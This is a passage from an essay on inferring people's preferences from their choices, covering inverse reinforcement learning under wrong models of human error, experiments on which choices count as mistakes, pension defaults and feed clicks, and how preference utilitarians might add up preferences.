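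Both successful methods also assume that an agent plans in the same way in every similar task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may have different biases in different tasks. It is also difficult to know the rewards outside a simulation. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which also learns how people behave from tasks with known rewards, accepts that methods using behaviour alone inevitably rely on strong assumptions. Sometimes the rewards are easy to guess. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions research in which the serving player's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, which makes the player's beliefs easier to identify. To learn Ines's errors this way, an observer would have to find tasks in which her goal is not in doubt, such as card games she wants to win, and then assume that she makes the same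 kinds of mistake with cigarettes.

### When the error model is slightly wrong

Any model of human error will be at least a little wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask how wrong it can be before an observer with unlimited data infers the wrong rewards. They first count an inference as correct if the inferred rewards and the true rewards have the same best policies.

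If the observer assumes perfect rationality, any departure from it removes the guarantee that the observer will identify the best policies. If the observer assumes noisy rationality instead, the guarantee holds as long as the person sometimes takes every action and, in each situation, takes the best ones most often. It doesn't matter exactly how often she makes each mistake. The guarantee doesn't cover Ines if her sister is right that she usually makes the wrong choice on her breaks.

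The observer can also rank all the other policies correctly, but only if the person follows the noisy-rationality formula exactly. The observer can still be wrong about β, because with complete data a wrong β only scales all the inferred rewards up or down. Real data are limited, which may be why *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that overestimating β does so much harm.

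The fact that a person's choices fit the formula is no evidence that she follows it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a closely related model of noisy choice can explain any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. If she didn't choose the way the model assumes, the rewards it assigns to her may not be her own.

Skalse and Abate suggested in 2022 that an observer who was slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future would presumably be only slightly wrong about the best policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that this is not guaranteed. Their scale for the distance between two reward functions runs from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other. Any error in the observer's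 discount rate, however small, can lead to an error close to 0.5 on this scale.

Even a tiny mistake about a person's discount rate can lead to a large error about her rewards, because some rewards cancel out at one discount rate but not at another. Suppose she values a reward one step away at 0.9 of its full value, but the observer thinks she values it at 0.95. Suppose also that a reward function gives her 95 for entering a room and takes away 100 when she leaves on the next step. The observer calculates the loss from leaving as 0.95 × 100 = 95, so a visit is worth nothing. The observer could therefore add these two rewards to any other explanation of her behaviour without changing what it predicts. But at her real discount rate, the loss is only 90, so she would gain 5 from every visit. The error grows with the size of the rewards that cancel. With 9,500 and 10,000 in place of 95 and 100,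 she would gain 500. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for an observer who is slightly wrong about what a person's actions lead to.

Small inaccuracies in the observed behaviour can be just as misleading. If β is 1 and one option is better by 0.01, a noisily rational person chooses it 50.25% of the time. An observer who recorded 49.75% would infer the opposite preference, which is the largest possible error on the scale.

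These are worst cases, and some are less alarming than they look. Someone who takes an option 50.25% of the time is nearly indifferent, so a machine that gave her the other one would leave her only slightly worse off. Few people would find it plausible that entering a room has a reward of 95 and leaving it a penalty of 100, and an observer who excluded such reward functions could avoid some of the trouble. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may help, but point out that the observer would have to be sure the true ones were not excluded. They also leave open whether the result about discounting applies to people who discount the future as the tempted walker did.

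*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more hopeful result. Suppose that in every environment a person behaves as if she were noisily rational, but with rewards slightly different from her true ones. Then acting on the inferred rewards in a new environment works about as well as her own choices would, apart from the error due to limited data. This result covers someone who is slightly mistaken about her goal, but not someone whose mistakes no nearby set of rewards could explain.

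### Estimating errors of a known kind

Much recent work assumes that people make a particular kind of error and estimates its extent. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates which features of a situation people tend to overlook. It says that researchers can in principle estimate the parameters of any random process if they have enough data and an accurate model of how the data arise. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates language models' preferences together with their errors, which may include repeating earlier moves, planning only one step ahead and occasional lapses. Neither method could discover an error that its designers hadn't listed.

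When observers know what error a person is making, the error can reveal more about her preferences than rational behaviour would. *Human irrationality* describes a person who could try for either of two rewards but might fall into a hole on the way. A rational person stays away from both, so an observer can't tell which she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the one she likes better, which shows the observer her preference.

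An observer can also mistake missing information for an error. A doctor may choose a treatment because of something she noticed about a patient but didn't record. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make such choices appear optimal. This helps avoid counting a sound choice as an error, but if the doctor did make a mistake, the method would still search for a change that makes it appear optimal.

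### Intervening to find out

Experiments might reveal biases that observation alone can't. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses between slot machines and learns from the results. An observer sees which machine she plays but not whether she wins.

Suppose the machines pay out 80% and 40% of the time, and the user notices every win but mistakes half her losses for wins. She will think she wins 80% + 10% = 90% of the time on the first machine and 40% + 30% = 70% on the second. She therefore plays exactly as an unbiased user would if the machines paid out 90% and 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only her choices can do no better than guess whether she is biased. An observer who also knew the machines' real odds could do better, as Kőszegi and Rabin's experimenter could with a fair coin.

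Confirmation bias is easier to expose by experiment. A user with this bias discounts losses on a machine she already believes in, and discounts them more the surer she is. If the observer makes the machine lose many times in a row, an unbiased user will lose faith in it and switch, while the biased user keeps playing. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the user trusts the machine strongly enough to begin with, the observer can tell the two apart with as little error as he likes by making the run of losses long enough. The test fails for a user who sometimes mistakes wins for losses but never losses for wins, because she reacts to the forced losses as anyone else would. Whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching is still open.

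The experiment doesn't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since their observer already knows what a person would do in every situation, including after a long run of losses. It works because Biechy and colleagues consider only two kinds of user, both of whom want to win. If a real person kept playing after fifty losses, she might still believe the machine was a good one, or she might be playing because she likes the lights.

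## How far verdicts depend on which choices are called mistakes

To find out whether someone is playing a losing slot machine by mistake, an observer could show her the record of her losses and see whether she stops. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried something similar with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They looked for choices that broke rules the participants had said they wanted to follow, then let the participants decide whether to give up the choice or the rule.

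### Rules people want and choices that break them

The rules were six axioms of decision theory, including one that forbids cycles, applied to lotteries with prizes of up to $30. For each rule, subjects decided whether to let it choose for them or to make the choice themselves, and the decision could affect their pay. On average, about 85% of subjects wanted a given rule to choose for them. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as taking C over A after taking A over B and B over C. Only about 10% wanted these, so most subjects weren't just agreeing to whatever the experimenters offered.

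Subjects then made 33 choices between lotteries that the researchers had picked because they expected people to break the rules. Subjects who had selected a rule were no more likely to follow it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't selected it, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the last stage, each subject saw the rules she had selected next to the choices that broke them. In one example from the paper, a black lottery gives a 20% chance of $10, a grey one a 40% chance of $6, and a white one a 20% chance of $7. A subject takes black when all three are available but grey when white is missing. White is plainly worse than black, so its presence shouldn't affect her choice, though it may make black look better by comparison. She could change either choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

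| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an option you didn't take doesn't change your choice | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| The same question gets the same answer | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| No cycles | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Swapping a part that two lotteries share doesn't change your choice | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Mixing both lotteries with the same third one doesn't change your choice | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
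| Take the lottery with better chances of a high prize, whatever counts as high | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Opposites of the rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(In the remaining cases, subjects did both or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.)

Nielsen and Rehbeck call a violation a mistake if the person wouldn't stand by it once she understood what the rule and her choices implied. By this standard, at least 47% of the conflicts contained a mistaken choice, and in another 13% the mistake was wanting the rule. Someone with a different model of error would count differently:

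| What counts as a mistaken choice | Share of the 468 conflicts |
|---|---|
| None, because every choice was the best at the time | 0% |
| Choices that no fixed ranking of the lotteries can explain | 33% |
| Choices that the person changed to fit the rule | 47% |
| Choices that broke a rule the person still wanted at the end | 84% |

The second row covers only the first three rules in the earlier table. A person could break the other three while following a fixed but odd ranking. If someone with a fixed ranking breaks one of the first three, at least one of their choices was wrong, but the ranking alone doesn't show which one, as with Rosa's two weeks of fruit. Subjects who changed a choice also showed which one they thought was wrong.

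This is better evidence than a consistency test provides, but it still depends on Nielsen and Rehbeck's assumption that a revised choice is closer to what the person wants, because she has more information when she makes it. An economist who relies only on choices could reply that she preferred grey at first and black later.

The method may also miss mistakes. 90% of subjects selected the last of the six rules, more than any other, but they changed their choices to fit it least often. Breaking it means taking a lottery that is worse in every respect that matters to someone who wants money. It is hard to believe that half of these people understood this and still wanted that lottery. Nielsen and Rehbeck can't tell whether subjects disagreed with the rule in these cases or didn't see how it applied. Tiredness may also have contributed. In a version of the experiment where subjects had to pay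 $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts unchanged at the first opportunity to revise and 65% at the last.

But some people may change their choices just because they have been shown a rule. Subjects changed their choices to fit the opposites of the rules in 20% of conflicts. In a follow-up with 500 people online, the researchers tested only independence, the rule about mixing lotteries that people break in the Allais paradox. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 24%. For the opposite rule, the figures were 31% and 22%, so these revisions are little evidence that participants found independence more convincing than its opposite.

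The online participants also took a test of questions that tempt people to give a quick wrong answer. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit independence 36% of the time and dropped the rule 17% of the time. Those who scored above average changed their choices 27% of the time and dropped the rule 30% of the time. The better reasoners sided with the rule less often, whereas one would expect the opposite if breaking independence were simply a reasoning error. The evidence that breaking a rule is a mistake is therefore much stronger for the first three rules than for independence.

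One participant said the choices that conflicted with the rule had troubled him most, and that he switched them all to what the rule would pick. He may have failed to act on a preference the first time, or, like Joe in the cafeteria, he may have had no settled preference and used the rule to make up his mind.

Ines could take part in a similar experiment, but her revisions might depend on whether someone asked her on a Sunday evening or during a break. It is fairly safe to assume that a later choice between lotteries is the better one, but an observer would have to decide when Ines is in a fit state to revise before assuming the same about choices that involve cravings.

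### Who wants the pension?

Nielsen and Rehbeck could show people their own conflicting choices, but an employer usually can't, because each employee faces only one default for the pension plan. Some employers leave people out unless they sign up, while others enrol them automatically and let them leave. More people join under automatic enrolment, and the employer has to work out what the extra members want.

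Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, introduce the problem with made-up figures about customers who let a company use their data, which can also be applied to a pension plan. Suppose 40% of employees join when they have to sign up, and 65% stay in when their employer enrols them automatically. If the default moves people in only one direction, then out of every 100 employees, 40 will be in the plan under either default, 35 will be out under either, and 25 will follow the default.

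The best default depends on why those 25 stay where they are. Suppose the 40 gain $200 each from being in the plan and the 35 gain $200 each from being out of it. An employee has to fill in a form to leave the default. The table gives the total loss to the 100 employees, compared with everyone getting the option they prefer without any trouble.

| Why 25 people stay at the default | Loss if people must sign up | Loss if enrolment is automatic | Better default |
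|---|---|---|---|
| They prefer whatever the default is, and the form costs nobody anything | $0 | $0 | neither |
| They would be $5 better off outside the plan, but the form costs anyone who fills it in $50 in time and trouble | $2,000 | $1,875 | automatic enrolment |
| They would be $5 better off outside, and wrongly think the form is a lot of trouble | $0 | $125 | signing up |
| They would be $200 better off in the plan, but keep putting off the form, which is no trouble | $5,000 | $0 | automatic enrolment |

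In the second row, signing up costs 40 people $50 each. Automatic enrolment costs the 35 who leave $50 each and the 25 who stay $5 each. In the third row, nobody loses anything by filling in the form, so only the $5 losses from automatic enrolment remain, and requiring people to sign up becomes the better default.

Every row produces the same enrolment figures. In the first two rows, everyone behaves rationally, since nobody should spend $50 to gain $5. So the rationality assumption alone doesn't settle which default is better, though it does rule out the third and fourth rows, in which the 25 make a mistake under one of the defaults. In the fourth row, they lose far more from that mistake than anyone loses in the first two.

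Real pension plans offer many contribution rates, and people may stay at the default for several reasons at once. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, study workplace pensions in the United States using models with realistic numbers. They consider the cost of opting out, procrastination, inattention and anchoring, which here means staying too close to the default rate because it is the starting point. They find that the best default, and how much it matters, depend on which of these explains people's behaviour and on which choices the analyst trusts as a guide to welfare. But they also find reasonably robust arguments for some defaults, so disagreement about which choices are mistakes doesn't make every default equally defensible.

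### Learning from people who go against the default

An employer could rule out some of these explanations with other evidence, for instance by timing how long the form takes. Goldin and Reck try to learn as much as possible about people's preferences without deciding why defaults work. They make four assumptions:

1. The default doesn't change which option a person prefers.
2. Which default an employee faces is unrelated to how she would choose under either one, as when an employer assigns defaults at random.
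3. Anyone who would choose the same option under both defaults prefers that option.
4. The default never pushes anyone away from itself.

The first assumption excludes the first row of the table. The fourth lets an observer learn from people who face only one default. An employee who signs up has gone against the default, so she would also have stayed in under automatic enrolment. An employee who leaves a plan that enrolled her would not have signed up for it herself. So 40% always want to be in and 35% always want to be out. Of the people whose choices don't depend on the default, 40/75, or about 53%, prefer the pension.

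Any number of the other 25% could prefer the pension, so the share of all employees who prefer it is between 40% and 65%. Without the fourth assumption, the range is much wider. Suppose 35% of employees are contrarians who join only if they have to sign up, 60% follow the default, and 5% always join. The same 40% and 65% would join under the two defaults, but only 5% of employees would choose consistently, so the share who prefer the pension could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. Goldin and Reck point out that in some cases most people could prefer one option even though most choose the other under every default.

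To narrow the range without guessing, an observer needs to know how the people who follow defaults differ from everyone else. Assuming that they don't differ is risky. If people leave a default only when a lot is at stake, those who want the pension badly will be more common among the consistent choosers than those who would mildly prefer to be without it. Goldin and Reck suggest comparing people who are alike in other ways, such as education, and assuming that within each group, following the default is unrelated to wanting the pension.

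They also suggest an experiment in which some people have to do something distracting before they choose, such as memorising a ten-digit number. This could make them more likely to follow the default without affecting what they want. Suppose that with the distraction, 30% sign up under one default and 72% stay in under the other. Then 30% are consistently in and 28% consistently out, down from 40% and 35%. The distraction has made another 17% of people follow the default, 10% who prefer the pension and 7% who don't. So 10/17, or 59%, of the people it affected prefer the pension. An observer would still have to assume that other people who follow defaults have similar preferences, but would at least know something about people whose choices depend on the default.

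When Goldin and Reck applied their methods to data from a pension plan, they found that a sizable majority of the consistent employees preferred to enrol. They also found a strong relationship between being sensitive to the default and wanting the pension, so the consistent employees aren't representative of the rest. Under further assumptions they consider plausible, they conclude that most employees overall preferred to be in the plan. Employees likely to leave the firm within two years were disproportionately likely to prefer staying out. This makes sense if they had less to gain from the plan, so it is some evidence that the method detects real preferences.

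### Before and after information

If researchers know of a situation in which everyone chooses what they prefer, they can avoid much of this work by using the choices made there to judge choices made elsewhere. As an example, Goldin and Reck cite Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), whose experiment compared the light bulbs people chose before and after receiving information.

Suppose an efficient bulb costs $3 more to make and sell than an ordinary one. A shopper would pay at most $2 extra for it, so she buys the ordinary one. After learning how much electricity each bulb uses, she would pay up to $5 extra. A $1.50 government subsidy would have led her to buy the efficient bulb even without this information. An observer who treats her first choice as her preference will conclude that she was right to buy the ordinary bulb and that the subsidy would be a waste, because the efficient bulb costs $3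 more but is worth only $2 more to her. An observer who trusts her second choice will conclude that she missed a gain of $2, which the subsidy would secure.

The second observer has a good argument, since how much electricity a bulb uses is a matter of fact and most people want lower bills. Bernheim would also set aside the first choice if she misunderstood what she was buying. But the information may have persuaded her to care more about saving energy, or she may have wanted to please whoever gave it to her. The observer could check by waiting a few months and seeing which bulb she buys when nobody is watching.

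Even if she really wants the efficient bulb, she may, like Romeo, have lacked information at first rather than reasoned badly. Her willingness to pay rises from $2 to $5 either way, so the experiment could give the right value for the bulb without showing whether she had made an error.

### Clicks

Many online feeds rank posts by how likely a user is to click on them. This amounts to treating each click as a preference. It causes problems similar to those with pensions, because people tend to click on whatever is at the top.

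Suppose a site shows each user two posts in random order, one about a quarrel between politicians and one with news from a friend, and each user clicks on one. The quarrel gets 70% of the clicks when it is first and 50% when it is second. Goldin and Reck's method implies that 50% of users would click on the quarrel in either position, 30% would click on the friend's news in either position, and 20% would click on whichever post came first. Among the 80% whose clicks don't depend on the order, about 63% (50/80) seem to prefer the quarrel. The site has corrected for one kind of error, the effect of order, and can claim to know what these users want.

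But the third assumption may be false here. Goldin and Reck warn that their method can't detect a bias that affects people the same way under every frame. They give the example of employers or researchers who vary the default but always offer a choice between money now and more money later. Someone who gives in to temptation will take the money now whichever option is the default, so the method will record that as her preference. Similarly, some users may click on quarrels wherever they appear and wish they hadn't. Of every 100 users, 50 always click on the quarrel. If 15 of those 50 wish they hadn't, only 35 of the 80 consistent users really prefer it, or about 44%, so those who prefer it go from a majority to a minority without any change in clicks.

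Goldin and Reck propose varying the source of the other bias too. In their example, researchers would also offer people the choice well in advance, when neither sum of money is available immediately. A site could similarly ask users in the morning which posts they want to see in the evening. If they choose fewer posts with quarrels in the morning than they click on in the evening, the site has found a second conflict between their choices and still has to decide which to trust.

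Or the site could offer a setting that hides quarrels. Users who switch it on and leave it on give fairly strong evidence that their clicks on quarrels were mistakes. But most users might never touch the setting, and the site would then have to work out whether they were happy with their feeds or just hadn't got round to changing them.

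## Adding up the preferences of many people

A feed can show different posts to different users, but a government has to set one tobacco tax rate for Ines, the colleague and everyone else, so it needs a way to weigh their preferences against one another. Preference utilitarians would add them up. *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) calls this step sum-ranking and objects that people then count as individuals no more than petrol tanks do in a study of national petrol consumption.

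To add up people's preferences, an observer needs a number for each person. If the numbers come from people's choices, both the numbers and their total depend on what the observer has assumed about mistakes in those choices.

### A total that never changes

If Ines is interpreted as fully satisfied, every choice she makes gets a reward of 1. Suppose an observer interprets a thousand people this way and each makes ten choices a day, for a daily total of 10,000. If a tobacco tax leads Ines not to smoke on her breaks, then not smoking is what she does when cigarettes are expensive, so that choice now gets the reward of 1 and the total stays at 10,000. The total would also be the same in a famine, when everyone chooses between two bad meals, as at a feast. As long as people make the same number of choices, a utilitarian relying on these totals has no reason to prefer one policy to another.

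The other two degenerate readings are no more useful. If everyone's preferences are frustrated, the total is always −10,000, and if nobody has any preferences, it is always 0. The readings differ only in what they imply about how many choices people should make. An extra choice raises the total if everyone is satisfied, so a utilitarian might want to give people pointless decisions to make. It lowers the total if everyone is frustrated, in which case a utilitarian might want to spare people from choosing at all.

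### Preferences about outcomes

People mostly care about what happens to them and to others, so suppose each person has a fixed ranking of outcomes and always chooses the highest-ranked one available. Suppose also that we can measure everyone's utility on the same scale.

The total can now rank different ways of sharing money. On one utility function that fits his purchases, Karl's utility is 10 when he has 10 to spend and 30 when he has 30. If he has 10 and receives another 20 from a rich neighbour, whose utility falls by 5, the total rises by 15.

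Joint action can also raise the total even when each person would lose by acting alone. If a hundred students' answers matched the averages in the TikTok survey, and a dollar were worth the same to each of them, switching TikTok off for all of them would raise the total by $2,400, although any student who left alone would be worse off by $55.

But the total never gives a reason to correct a choice for the chooser's own sake. If a planner got Ines to choose differently from the same menu, the total could rise only if somebody else gained. A utilitarian who assumes rationality can therefore tax her cigarettes because the colleague dislikes the smoke, but not because smoking frustrates her own preferences. Similarly, this utilitarian's total would not include the $5,000 that procrastinators lost in the pension example.

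### Why add at all?

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, write that earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick took adding for granted, and that John Harsanyi finally argued for it. Harsanyi's essay in Sen and Williams's book starts from three conditions:

1. Each person's preferences, including preferences among gambles, satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice under uncertainty.
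2. The preferences of someone judging on behalf of society satisfy the same axioms.
3. If at least one person prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A, the person judging prefers A.

Given the axioms, we can represent each person j by a utility function Uⱼ, such that j prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. Harsanyi's theorem is that the person judging must then rank situations by a weighted sum,

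W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ,

in which every weight is positive. If the judge must also treat everyone alike, the weights are equal.

An example shows why the conditions lead to a sum. Suppose a prize is worth 1 to whichever of Rosa and Karl gets it and 0 to the other, and sharing it is worth 0.5 to each. If they toss a coin for the prize, each has an expected utility of 0.5, so both are indifferent between tossing and sharing. A judge who goes by their preferences must be indifferent too. The second condition requires the judge to value the toss at the average of its two results. Sharing must therefore be worth the average of Rosa having the prize and Karl having it, with no bonus for equality. Anyone who thinks sharing is better has to reject one of the conditions.

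The theorem doesn't provide a way to put Rosa's and Karl's utilities on the same scale, and equal weights mean little without a common scale. It also requires preferences that many people don't seem to have. Someone who makes the common pair of choices in the Allais paradox violates the first condition, so she has no utility function of this kind to add to the sum.

Critics of Harsanyi object that gambles show only how people feel about gambling. Harsanyi replies that they also show how much people care about the prizes. If a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, winning must matter to him at least a thousand times as much as losing $5, perhaps because he badly needs a car. But this assumes that he knows the odds. If he wrongly believes his chance is one in 200, his purchase is evidence only that winning matters to him at least 200 times as much as losing $5. An observer who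 overlooks his mistake would think his desire is five times as strong as the evidence supports.

### True preferences

Harsanyi adds up only people's true preferences, not the manifest preferences shown by their behaviour. A person's true preferences are those they would have with all the relevant information, the most careful reasoning and a state of mind that helps them choose rationally. Harsanyi later calls these "informed preferences" in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. His example is Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly thinks it works best. Medicine A works best, so Ron's informed preference is for A.

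This definition is a rough model of error, in which bad choices come from ignorance, careless thinking and strong emotion. An observer needs only a medical fact to correct Ron's choice, but to say that Ines makes a mistake on her breaks, the observer has to decide that a craving is the wrong state of mind to choose in.

Harsanyi would leave that decision to Ines. He holds that a drug user's informed preference is whatever the user decides after careful reflection, and he treats seeking medical help as a sign that someone seriously wants to stop. Once Ines has thought it over, the cigarettes she smokes on her breaks lower the total if she has signed up for a stop-smoking course and raise it if she has decided to go on smoking.

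The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a different test, which Harsanyi rejects. For Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly and vividly imagines the consequences of satisfying it and of not satisfying it. Harsanyi objects that an addict's craving might survive this even though the addict judges that he would be better off without it. Harsanyi sees no reason for the addict to accept the result. If Ines wants to quit but her craving would survive the procedure, Harsanyi would count her wish to quit, but Brandt's test would class her craving as rational. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, finds it troubling that different ways of idealizing preferences can lead to very different results, but he would rather pick a plausible one than not idealize preferences at all.

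Harsanyi also excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the total, even when they are a person's true preferences, free of error. To apply this rule, an observer has to know people's motives. Someone who would rather split $20 equally with a stranger than take $11 and leave the stranger $25 may be fair-minded or envious. Her choice is the same either way, but her preference counts only if she is fair-minded.

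### Finding the preferences in a physical world

Harsanyi starts with a list of people, but Oesterheld (2015) tries to do without one in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*. He uses cellular automata, simple model worlds made of cells that change state according to fixed rules. Such a world doesn't come with a list of agents or their utility functions, so a utilitarian has to work out which patterns of cells have preferences and what those preferences are.

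For each pattern s and each utility function u, Oesterheld calculates

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) ÷ P(s).

P(s | u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent trying to maximize u would choose the pattern s. P(u) is how plausible u is before we look at the pattern, and Oesterheld suggests making it lower for more complicated functions. P(s) is how probable the pattern is, averaged over all utility functions.

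A pattern therefore gets a preference for an outcome if it is unusually good at bringing that outcome about. Nearly everything increases disorder, so an increase in disorder is poor evidence of a preference for disorder. Oesterheld expects patterns such as rocks to get mostly constant utility functions, which have the same value whatever happens and so make no difference to any decision.

The utility functions rank entire histories of the world. A pattern's welfare in a given history is the average of the values that all possible utility functions assign to that history, weighted by P(u | s). The utilitarian total adds up the welfare of every pattern that exists at any time.

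To apply this to Ines, suppose only two utility functions are possible and they are equally plausible at the outset. One assigns 1 to a life with cigarettes and 0 to a life without, and the other does the reverse. Suppose also that an approximately rational agent would be nine times as likely to choose a pattern like Ines in order to smoke as in order to quit. The two functions then have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so her welfare is 0.9 if she smokes and 0.1 if she quits. Oesterheld thinks there is no further fact about which function is really hers, so the 0.1 is the weight that quitting gets in her welfare, not the chance that she secretly wants to quit.

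Unlike the flat total, this one can rank different futures. It also avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem, because Oesterheld fixes the planner in advance by assuming that agents are approximately rational. Such an agent is unlikely to act against its own preferences, so the reading on which Ines always picks what she likes least gets little weight. This assumption is less helpful with ordinary failings. If a craving makes Ines very good at obtaining cigarettes and bad at avoiding them, the formula treats that as evidence that she wants them.

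Oesterheld points out that nobody could compute the total, even for a small model world, and warns that trivial patterns with trivial preferences might dominate it. He sets aside the question of how to compare different patterns' utilities.

### What purchases can show without a sum

Some judgements about groups don't require comparisons between people. A division of goods is Pareto efficient if no other division of the same goods would make somebody better off without making anybody worse off. In *Empirical Welfare Economics*, Chambers and Echenique (2021) ask what a planner can infer about efficiency from a list of each person's purchases.

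Karl bought (4, 3) for 10, when (7, 1) would have cost him 9. Suppose another shopper, Lena, bought (4, 2) for 6 when apples and pears each cost 1, so (1, 4) would have cost her 5. Suppose Karl now has (7, 1) and Lena has (1, 4). If Karl gave Lena three apples for two pears, he would have (4, 3) and she would have (4, 2). Each of them chose that bundle before, when the one they have now would have been cheaper. If more fruit is better and their tastes haven't changed, both would gain from the trade, so the present division is inefficient.

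Chambers and Echenique assume that people like having more, and that an average of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of the two. They prove that people's purchases can then rule out a division as inefficient only if they point to a better one. In a better division, everyone gets a bundle revealed preferred to what they have, or an average of such bundles, and the preference is strict for at least one person. If the purchases point to no better division, some utility functions that fit everyone's purchases would make the original division efficient. Two divisions may each pass this test although no single set of utility functions would make both efficient.

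The test is also very permissive. Giving Karl all thirteen pieces of fruit passes the test, because any other division would leave him with less. In Tomasik's example, a billionaire walks past a homeless girl who needs a winter coat. Buying her one isn't a Pareto improvement if he would rather keep the money, though most people would want him to do it.

The test also relies on the rationality assumption. If Lena bought apples by mistake and prefers pears, the exchange that looks better for both of them makes her worse off.

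### Comparing strengths between people

To say that the girl would gain more than the billionaire would lose, we have to compare their preferences. Tomasik gives a simpler case, a universe with only two people. Chris wants to build domino towers, and Dorothy's desire to prevent them is twice as strong, so the total favours her. But their rankings alone don't show that her preference is stronger. We could multiply all of Chris's utilities by ten without changing his ranking, and the total would then favour him.

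In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) explains that a utilitarian only has to compare differences in utility. If we added 100 to all of Dorothy's numbers, the totals with and without towers would rise by the same amount. So we have to know whether Dorothy would gain more than Chris would lose, but not whether she is happier than he is.

In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) argue that comparing well-being between people is harder for preference-based theories than for hedonism. A hedonist might compare people's brain states, but a preference theorist starts with a separate ranking for each person and no obvious way to connect them. Greaves and Lederman also think some comparisons are plainly true. For example, someone who gives $5 towards a mosquito net loses far less than the child who sleeps under it can expect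 to gain.

Harsanyi's solution is to imagine being the other person, with that person's tastes and upbringing, and to judge how much each outcome would then matter. This relies on what he calls the similarity postulate, the assumption that people's basic reactions are much the same once we allow for such differences. He accepts that no observation could test this. He defends it as the same sort of assumption as a scientist's preference for simple hypotheses, and points out that we already use it when we assume that other people have feelings.

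Some of Harsanyi's followers base comparisons on "extended preferences", such as a preference for being Makena and eating meat over being Laurence and eating fish. Greaves and Lederman think people can have such preferences, but doubt that extended preferences solve the problem. They argue that, depending on the details, the resulting theory will conflict with people's preferences about their own lives, leave too many comparisons unsettled, or involve other commitments that Greaves and Lederman find unattractive.

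Another option is to rescale everyone's utilities so that each person's worst possible outcome is 0 and best is 100. Tomasik objects that if an agent's only possible outcomes were eating 62 cookies and eating 63, the extra cookie would count as much as the difference between days of torture and a fulfilling life would for someone else.

The similarity postulate is most useful when people behave alike. If one person nearly always picks X and another picks Y only slightly more often than X, the postulate doesn't show whether the second person cares less or chooses less carefully.

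### Consistency counted as strength

In the noisy rationality model, the probability that someone picks the better of two options depends only on the product of β, which measures their consistency, and how much better the option is for them. An observer can work out this product from people's choices but can't separate its two factors, so they can't tell whether one person has a stronger preference than another or just chooses more consistently.

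Suppose three people must share either X or Y, and we can compare the strengths of their preferences. Ada prefers X by 1 and has a consistency of 2, so she picks X 88% of the time. Ben and Cleo each prefer Y by 1 but have a consistency of 0.5, so each picks Y only 62% of the time. The true total favours Y by 2 − 1 = 1.

An observer who sees only their choices can calculate a product of 2 for Ada and 0.5 for each of the others. If the observer assumes that everyone has a consistency of 1 and so treats these products as the strengths, the total favours X by 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.

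| What the observer assumes | Ada's preference for X | Ben's and Cleo's preferences for Y | Inferred total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three have a consistency of 1 | 2 | 0.5 each | X by 1 |
| Ada has a consistency of 2, the others 1 | 1 | 0.5 each | neither |
| Ada has a consistency of 2, the others 0.5 | 1 | 1 each | Y by 1 |

Each row fits the choices perfectly, and more choices of the same kind wouldn't help. Ben and Cleo lose in the first row because the observer mistakes their carelessness for indifference. The same could happen to anyone who answers in a hurry or finds the questions confusing.

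If the strengths of different people's preferences can't be compared, the example has no true total, and none of the rows is right or wrong. The observer can still calculate a total, but it would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

One way around the problem is to offer money. If Ben picks X and Y equally often when X comes with $20, then Y is better for him than X by as much as $20 is worth to him, however consistently he chooses. The observer could do the same with Ada and Cleo and add up the dollars. But this sum assumes that $20 is worth the same to all three. As Tomasik points out, measuring preferences by what people would pay gives the most weight to the rich.

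### Pooling comparisons to train language models

Developers who train a chatbot on human comparisons usually collect them from many people and fit a single set of rewards, as though one noisily rational person had made every comparison. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this overlooks how far people's values differ. The method also doesn't reliably give the utilitarian total.

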